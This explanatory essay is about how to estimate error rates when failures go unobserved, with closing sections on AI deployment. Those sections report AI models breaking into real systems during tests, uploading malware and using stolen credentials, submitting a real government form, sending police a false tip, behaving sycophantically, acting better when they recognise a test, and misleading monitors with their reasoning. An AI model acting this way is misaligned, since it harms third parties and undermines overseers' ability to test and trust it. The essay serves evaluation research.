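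To test whether the experts' estimates were reliable, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and hid the outcome. The experts gave every one of them a better than 25% chance of recovery. But this test was easier than the real task, because the experts saw information right up to discharge, which probably included signs of improvement. For the patients who died, there is no outcome to check the estimates against. The experts also knew that these patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less plausible.

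### Organ donations that did not go ahead

Sometimes a patient survives the decision, revealing an error that death would have hidden. This happened at Network for Hope, which arranges organ donations in Kentucky and parts of Ohio and West Virginia. Some of its donors are not brain-dead. Their families have agreed to withdraw life support, and surgeons remove the organs after the heart has stopped and staff have watched the patient for five minutes. If the patient takes too long to die, the organs no longer qualify for donation and the attempt ends.

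The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which oversees the American transplant system, reviewed the records of 351 patients for whom Network for Hope had attempted a donation without recovering any organs. It found concerning features in 103 cases (29.3%). In 73 of them, the patient's neurological condition at some point made donation after withdrawal of life support unsuitable. The records of at least 28 patients gave no time of death, which suggests that these patients may have left hospital alive.

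According to Advisory Board (2025), a 50-year-old man who had overdosed began to stir and look around within an hour of being taken off life support in December 2022. Staff continued the donation process for another 40 minutes, until his organs no longer qualified, and then moved him to intensive care. He sat up and talked with his family before dying three days later. If he had died in the first hour, surgeons could have taken his organs, and his case would have counted as a completed donation.

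Drugs may explain some of these mistakes, because heavy intoxication can look like permanent brain damage. HRSA found evidence of drug use behind the injury in 98 of the 351 cases, while Network for Hope had recorded only 28 as drug intoxication. In 20 cases, staff failed to recognise how well an intoxicated patient's brain was working.

The 29.3% does not apply to donations that went ahead. Signs of improvement are a reason to stop, so problems should be more common among the cancelled attempts. But HRSA found that staff sometimes recorded such signs and carried on, so some completed donations may have involved them too. The records of those donors still exist, and reviewers could search them for the same warnings. That would show how often staff ignored a warning, but not which patients would have recovered.

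"Concerning" is also a judgement, and reviewers disagreed about it. The national transplant network's own review of Network for Hope reported no major concerns, although its panel left 47 cases unfinished. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced HRSA's findings, it said the 28 patients "may not have been deceased" when organ procurement began. But every patient in this type of donation is alive when preparations begin, so the missing times of death are more informative, though they could partly reflect poor record-keeping.

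### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Matching fails when decision-makers see something that researchers do not. Researchers can solve this problem when cases are assigned to decision-makers by chance. Many courts assign bail hearings to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and researchers can observe what happens after their release.

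Here are three invented judges, with results for every 100 defendants.

| Judge | Released | Released, then missed court | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 7 | 30 |
| Middle | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Lenient | 90 | 14 | 10 |

The lenient judge's results help estimate how many of the strict judge's 30 detainees would have come to court, which the strict judge's own results can't show. If the lenient judge had released everyone, at least 14 in 100 defendants would have missed court, and at most 24 if all ten detainees had missed it too. Because cases were assigned at random, the same limits apply to the strict judge's defendants. Seven of the people the strict judge released missed court, so between seven and 17 of the 30 detainees would have missed it. The strict judge therefore detained between 13 and 23 people unnecessarily, or 43% to 77% of the 30.

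To get a single number, an analyst has to extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. A straight line fitted to the three judges' results gives 17 missed appearances per 100 defendants, and a curve through all three points gives 19. The strict judge's unnecessary detentions come to 20 using the straight line and 18 using the curve.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used this kind of extrapolation in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). They asked whether New York City judges treated Black and white defendants differently when both posed the same risk of misconduct before trial. They could not tell from released defendants alone, so they extrapolated across judges to estimate each group's average risk, including the people judges had detained. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates reflected unequal treatment of defendants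 with the same risk.

This estimate relies on an assumption about the last ten defendants, whom nobody has observed after release. Even the lenient judge would not release them, so they could be far more likely to miss court than the trend implies. If all ten would miss court, the strict judge's unnecessary detentions fall to 13, regardless of the fitted line. The possible error is smaller when the most lenient judges release nearly everyone, because the estimate then depends little on the shape of the curve.

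Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, did part of the comparison without extrapolating. They started with defendants whom lenient New York judges had released, because those defendants' outcomes were known. An algorithm then chose which of them to detain, riskiest first, until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm needed fewer additional detentions than the stricter judges to reduce missed court dates by the same amount.

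The researchers' best-known estimates are that the algorithm could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detentions by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. Both estimates involve releasing some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to infer how those people would behave from similar people who were released. If judges had good reasons for detaining them that the data do not record, the estimated gains are too large.

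Random assignment does not make the decision-makers equally skilled, either. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists reading chest X-rays in American veterans' hospitals. A missed pneumonia usually becomes apparent within days, when the patient returns still ill. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

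This finding complicates any trend line across judges. If lenient judges are also worse at spotting risk, they don't simply release everyone a strict judge would plus a few more, so the line reflects both leniency and skill. The problem doesn't affect the range of 13 to 23, which assumes only that the judges see the same mix of defendants.

Intensive care doctors who work by rota could provide a similar comparison. It would be weaker, because families share in the decision and in some countries nearly all doctors withdraw life support when the signs are bad enough. The Korean hospitals resemble a judge who releases almost everyone, except that patients were not assigned to them at random.

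### Which mistakes decision-makers get to see

Withdrawing life support too early is a wrongful action, and continuing it for someone who will never recover is a wrongful omission. Doctors can observe the omissions. In the study by Lagebrant and colleagues, up to a quarter of the matched patients with two bad signs were alive after six months with severe disability, and their doctors and families knew it. When doctors withdraw support too early, the patient dies before anyone can learn that they would have woken.

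Bail judges get similarly lopsided feedback. They may hear about a released defendant who vanished, but a defendant jailed unnecessarily looks the same as one whose detention was justified. Radiologists learn of a missed pneumonia when the patient comes back. If they diagnose pneumonia in someone who doesn't have it, the patient takes antibiotics and gets better, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

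People who learn only from the mistakes they can see will tend to become too quick to act. Doctors who remember patients they kept alive in a hopeless condition will withdraw support sooner, and each death will seem to confirm that they were right. Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists treat missing a case of pneumonia as worse than raising a false alarm. That preference makes medical sense because untreated pneumonia can kill, but the feedback would push radiologists the same way even if it couldn't. Criminal courts usually get the opposite feedback, because innocent prisoners have a strong reason to expose wrongful convictions, while guilty people who were acquitted keep quiet.

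More experience does not cure the bias, which may also have affected the specialists whom Elmer and colleagues recruited. They had built their expertise on patients whose deaths after withdrawal could never show that their prognoses were wrong. Specialists at the hospital that had treated the patients in the study gave lower chances of recovery than specialists elsewhere.

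## What can be said when no error has been seen yet?

A surgeon may have performed a new operation 300 times without a death, and a developer may have sent an AI system 300 dangerous requests without getting a harmful answer. Approving the operation or releasing the system is an error if failures are more common than the decision-maker believes. Seeing no failures in 300 attempts limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

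### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 1%. Excluding rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 cases.

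The trials have to be independent. If a developer's 300 requests are really 30 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/30, or 10%. Somebody also has to notice the failures. If each failure has only a 25% chance of being noticed, 300 clean trials rule out only true error rates above 4%.

The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits overstates the risk even more. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each tested 300 times without a failure. Adding the ten limits of 1% gives 10% for the whole procedure, but the correct limit for the sum of the failure rates is still 1%. If the rates really added up to 10%, the chance of no failure in all 3,000 tests would be practically zero.

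### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis can produce an estimate as well as a limit. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the trials, and updates it with the results. The table compares two priors after the same 300 failure-free trials.

| Prior | Average rate before | Average rate after | 95% limit after | Chance that the next 300 are clean |
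|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% | 50% |
| Informed: equivalent to 998 earlier clean trials | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.23% | 81% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of four. With the informed prior, the new trials barely changed the estimate, so nearly all the confidence came from the basis for the prior. If the 998 earlier trials involved an easier operation or healthier patients, that confidence is misplaced.

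A flat prior isn't neutral either, since the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who knows nothing, gives an average of 0.17%, half the flat prior's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out this kind of conflict and argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", because deliberately pessimistic figures can backfire in later decisions. For example, suppose an established operation kills 0.5% of patients. A hospital that treats the 1% limit as the new operation's death rate will keep the old one. Yet if the new operation also killed 0.5% of patients, the chance of seeing 300 cases without a death would be only 22%, so the evidence mildly favours the new operation, and rejecting it could be a wrongful omission.

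### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Some systems have to be safer than any practical number of trials could show. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners: fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for more than 340 years.

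Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

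Engineers also cannot safely assume that software will handle a situation just because it handled similar ones. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, but a program that works with inputs of 30 and 40 may crash at 35.

Later work addresses how much a clean record should add to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose the way they designed and built a system makes them 90% sure that it fails once in a billion hours, and they believe that otherwise it fails once in a million. After 10,000 hours without a failure, they should be 90.1% sure, and after three million, 99.4% sure. But if the alternative is one failure in 100 million hours, three million clean hours raise their confidence only to 90.2%.

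Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers this approach more realistic than judging a car by its mileage alone, because nobody would build one without precautions that justify some confidence. He adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on confidence beforehand. It is therefore easier to use a clean test record to show that a claim is overconfident than to justify an ambitious claim.

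### 271 million driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. Measuring that rate to within about 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said the longest record any developer had at the time was about 1.3 million miles.

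By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are derived from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
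| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

With only three crashes, the upper end of the 95% interval is about nine, still roughly 85% below the 58 expected. The comparison for injuries also depends on how many human crashes go unreported, which Waymo assumes is 32%, based on a federal estimate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

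The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 through 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own data to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash.

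The evidence now supports the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile, including serious ones, than human drivers on surface streets in its cities. It doesn't yet support a separate claim about deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for one. Even with no deaths, its mileage would barely be enough under the rule of three to show a death rate below the national one. A single death would raise the mileage needed to about 430 million. The national rate is also only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads.

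Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and its cities get no appreciable snow. The comparison also combines all versions of its software, so the record is weaker evidence about the next version. Because the cars share software, a bad update could cause many crashes at once, and a long run of safe miles under earlier versions can't rule that out.

Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years assumed a small test fleet, and Waymo avoided that limit by carrying passengers while it gathered evidence. But Strigini distinguishes between judging a vehicle that has already operated on a large scale and deciding whether to allow that operation. Most of the 271 million miles came too late to inform Waymo's first decisions to release its cars.

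### Extrapolating from milder events

If disasters are too rare to count, researchers can count near misses and less serious accidents, then multiply their rate by the share that turn into disasters. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested judging driverless cars by crashes, which would take only about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. In a reply, Martyn Thomas (2016) added that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

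Even under similar conditions, the share of incidents that turn into disasters can change. In Waymo's comparison, about 5.7% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers involve a serious injury or a death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number. One likely reason is that front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

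Here the extrapolation was too pessimistic, but it could equally be too optimistic. Waymo gives the example of a technology that causes deaths but few serious injuries, which would look safe to anyone who counted only the injuries. Near misses are a poor guide to disasters that have different causes. The count also depends on how willing people are to report near misses, so a careful company can look more dangerous than a careless one.

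Simulation is another way to study rare outcomes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about human mistakes, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

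### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model partly randomises its answers, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Testers can therefore measure how close a request comes to causing a failure, even if a single answer would probably have been harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the tests. (Records of models already in use are a separate source of evidence.)

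Researchers start with a few hundred or a thousand test requests and measure the probability, p, that each one produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extend it to rarer requests, such as the worst one in 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, and it holds only if the highest scores follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution.

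On such a line, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves.

| Requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

If this pattern holds for all 1,000 requests, a tester who tried each one once would have about a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 100,000 requests, the behaviour would almost certainly appear several times.

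Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by a factor of thousands on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

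They also forecast whether instructions giving a model a particular job would lead it to choose harmful options, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the errors were larger, at 14 points and 18 for the simpler method, on questions where none of the test instructions had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

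The method has several weaknesses. With only ten scores, chance has a large effect on the line, and the test set may be too small to show how the most extreme requests behave. The test requests also have to resemble those that people will send, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular models receive billions of requests. Somebody also has to recognise a harmful answer when the model gives it, so the method can't forecast mistakes that look harmless during testing and turn out to be harmful years later.

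### Disasters that would leave no observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so every historical record we have comes from a world where no such catastrophe has happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the risk of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

In their example, 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Eruptions occur on 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 with anyone to study the past. Only 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their record, but the true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

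This gap is larger for deadlier events. If nobody can survive an event, no surviving record can include one, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about its probability. They criticise physicists who argued that particle colliders are safe because Earth has survived billions of years of natural high-energy collisions. They accept that evidence from outside Earth's history, such as surveys of nearby stars, largely avoids the problem.

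In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people find one eruption in the last 11 periods and want to know whether the chance per period is one in two or one in 11. The table shows the results for 100,000 planets at each of these two rates, again with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| | Chance of one in two | Chance of one in 11 |
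|---|---|---|
| Planets where people survive all 11 periods | 139 | 39,104 |
| Survivors with exactly one eruption on record | 54 | 3,855 |
| Share of survivors with that record | 39% | 10% |

Among survivors, the probability of a record with one eruption is 39% if the chance of an eruption is one in two, and 10% if it is one in 11. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive if the chance is one in 11. Combining the two makes the observed history about 72 times as likely with a chance of one in 11, the same as the frequency on record, as with a chance of one in two. If the chance were one in two, survivors would find a frequency 5.5 times too low, but this doesn't mean they should multiply the frequency they find by 5.5.

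*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument about a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue if catastrophes are rare. If its inhabitants correct their records for the fact that their sky is blue, they must also count the blue sky as evidence of low risk, and the two adjustments cancel out.

The dispute is about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it, their long lives are little evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not it worked. If the researcher instead picks ten young people who follow it and they all live to 100, that is strong evidence that it works. Ćirković and colleagues in effect treat humanity like the centenarians in the first study. Thomas argues that a Martian, whose existence didn't depend on Earth's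 volcanoes, could clearly use Earth's survival as evidence, and that people on Earth have essentially the same information. Thomas's argument seems better, though Thomas acknowledges that it relies on a contested view about how to reason from one's own existence.

If he is right, a long history can exclude high natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is roughly a million times more likely if the annual chance of natural extinction is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. Newer dangers have much shorter records. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but even if the annual chance had been constant, the rule of three would exclude only values above about 3.7%.

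## How could error rates be estimated for decisions to deploy AI systems?

Developers who deploy an AI system usually give reasons for thinking it is safe, for example that it refuses to help build weapons or that filters block dangerous answers. A deployment decision is an error if those reasons were false at release, whether or not harm followed. If a developer says its filters are on when they are off, the decision is an error even if no user ever asks for anything dangerous. If the reasons were true and someone suffers a harm that the developer had openly accepted as possible, the decision was not an error.

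A lapse at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows why harm isn't part of the definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If Anthropic relied on those filters when it gave the contractors access, that decision was wrong even if none of them typed anything harmful.

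Some grounds are too vague to check. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Claude models acting against their developer's intentions in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Neither a catastrophe nor a year without one would prove whether this was right. But such broad conclusions rest on narrower claims. In a later risk report, Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, among its safeguards. Anyone with the records could check years later whether that monitoring was running.

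Developers also have to record their reasons for a release beforehand, because a developer that writes them down afterwards can leave out any that have already failed. Bowman and colleagues published their report in October 2025, but the models it covers were already in use that summer. Outside review makes such omissions harder, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this report.

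### Releases, systems and single runs

There are too few releases to estimate an error rate precisely by counting the mistaken ones. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year and later called one of them a mistake. That gives an estimated error rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. Even if none of the five had been a mistake, an error rate of 45% would still have been plausible.

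Another option is to track each deployed system and record how long it takes for one of the reasons for judging it safe to prove false. Survival curves can account for systems that developers retire before that happens. Lee and colleagues did something similar with recalls of 950 medical devices, but no chatbot developer has 950 comparable systems, and new versions soon replace old ones. This method can show how long flaws take to surface, but it can't yet give a precise error rate.

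Only individual interactions are numerous enough for statistics. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the equivalent is a run, or one attempt at a task. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises some of Anthropic's figures for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Automated monitors found it circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses and behaving in a clearly dishonest way in under 0.0002%. These rates exclude any cases the monitors missed.

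An AI system's failure rate per run can show whether the decision to release it was wrong, although it is not the error rate of release decisions. Suppose a developer releases an agent on the grounds that it will break a restriction in fewer than one run in 10,000. If a random sample later shows that it did so in one run in 1,000 from the start, the stated ground was false. Millions of runs are available to judge this one decision.

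### What a developer can take back

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Even if the original refuses dangerous requests, a modified copy may comply with them a week later, so the developer needs to show that the model would be safe even after such changes. The developer also has no record of what people do with their copies.

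A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer keeps the logs and can withdraw the model within a day or so. Withdrawing it doesn't undo harm already done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public software registry. PyPI removed the program after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

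### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The detection lag was about three days. Staff changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say what share of conversations it had examined.

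The automated tests before release had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so the test in this case was likely to favour a flaw that the training had encouraged. The two sources of feedback therefore gave less assurance than they seemed to.

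OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call". Whether it was a wrong deployment as defined above depends on which grounds count. The company's safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and it reported no error in those results. But its experts also checked whether the model followed OpenAI's published guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, and the updated model did not follow them.

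The lag was short because the flaw showed up in ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A flaw that appeared in one conversation in ten million could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Claude's intrusions and the false police tip

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incidents happened in April, about three months earlier. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

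A fourth incident took about seven months to find. It happened in January 2026, and the first search had left out the set of transcripts that recorded it. Anthropic came across it in August while collecting material for METR, then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The extended search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

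Finding all four again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since all involved tests built by the same outside company, so we can infer little from the result about how well the search would find a different kind of intrusion.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of less serious cases in which its models had submitted forms on real websites, run commands on a server and got around restrictions on data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the example of an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model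 submitted the real form instead.

The most widely reported case was a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

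On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that Claude had sent police a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder 72 days earlier, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't noticed the tip because it had gone to spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. It is unclear what share of its records Anthropic searched in the review that found the tip.

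| Error | Detection lag | Who found it | Records searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | About 3 days | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | Not stated |
| Three intrusions by Claude | Up to about 3 months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 test runs |
| Fourth intrusion by Claude | About 7 months | Anthropic, while collecting files for METR | Outside the first search; later about 481 million transcripts |
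| False police tip | 72 days | Anthropic | Unclear |

Claude's errors happened in tests and internal use, so they don't show that any public release was wrong. But letting a model act on live systems is also a deployment decision, and it can rest on false beliefs. For example, Anthropic wrongly believed that the cybersecurity tests were cut off from the internet.

The choice of denominator matters as much here as it did for Justice Scalia's 0.027%. Six intrusive runs among the 141,006 in the first search is about one in 23,500. Seven among the 481 million transcripts in the second is about one in 69 million. Neither figure measures how Claude behaves when it meets the same situation again. Anthropic built a simulated test with the features of the PyPI incident, and Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for that incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.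 The rates from the two searches are low mainly because Claude was seldom in that situation.

### Why the known errors are a biased sample

Tests understate a model's failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), describes three families of scenarios that Anthropic wrote to tempt models into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic withheld the full results and said it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations.

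A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can have a measured failure rate far below its true one. Suppose it fails in 2% of the situations it treats as real and never fails in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

Models can also mistake a real system for a simulation. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. In the later re-creation, newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Some of them might have held back in a real system, so a test can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Anthropic says that designing tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem, and that its own checks before release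 gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

Questioning the model afterwards is inconclusive. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Loeffler's team promised prisoners anonymity for a similar reason, but could at least check some answers against official records.

Reviewers can miss errors when logs are incomplete, and they cannot estimate an error rate for runs that left no record. The first search missed the January intrusion because nobody had listed those runs as having internet access. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the company's August 2026 report covers a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

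Better protection can also make the record harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. This is sensible, but it creates selective labels, because nobody can observe what the model would have done next. In one of the July incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack on its own once it concluded that the target was real. If the classifier had blocked it earlier, nobody would have known that it would stop. In most of Anthropic's reruns from points in that transcript, the model continued the attack.

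A model's justifications for its actions can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had at first drawn a similar conclusion. In July, they described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to training failures. In September, they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its statements.

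Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on press reports, so they miss incidents that journalists never hear about. Neither the police nor the organisations that Anthropic reached after the July search had noticed anything, so reporters would probably never have learned of these cases if the company had stayed silent. Press reports also cluster after a scandal. The Hugging Face disclosure prompted a search that turned up intrusions from earlier months, and a chart of cases by publication date would show a sudden outbreak in the summer of 2026. Charting the cases by the date they happened would correct the timing, but would still omit any cases that nobody looked for.

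Finally, developers decide how hard to search for incidents and have had wide discretion over what to publish. A developer that never searched would have none to report and would appear safest. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. That number can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the two companies searched different records and may have used different criteria for what to count.

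The law doesn't yet remove this incentive. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Trump administration officials said on 9 October they were now requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive.

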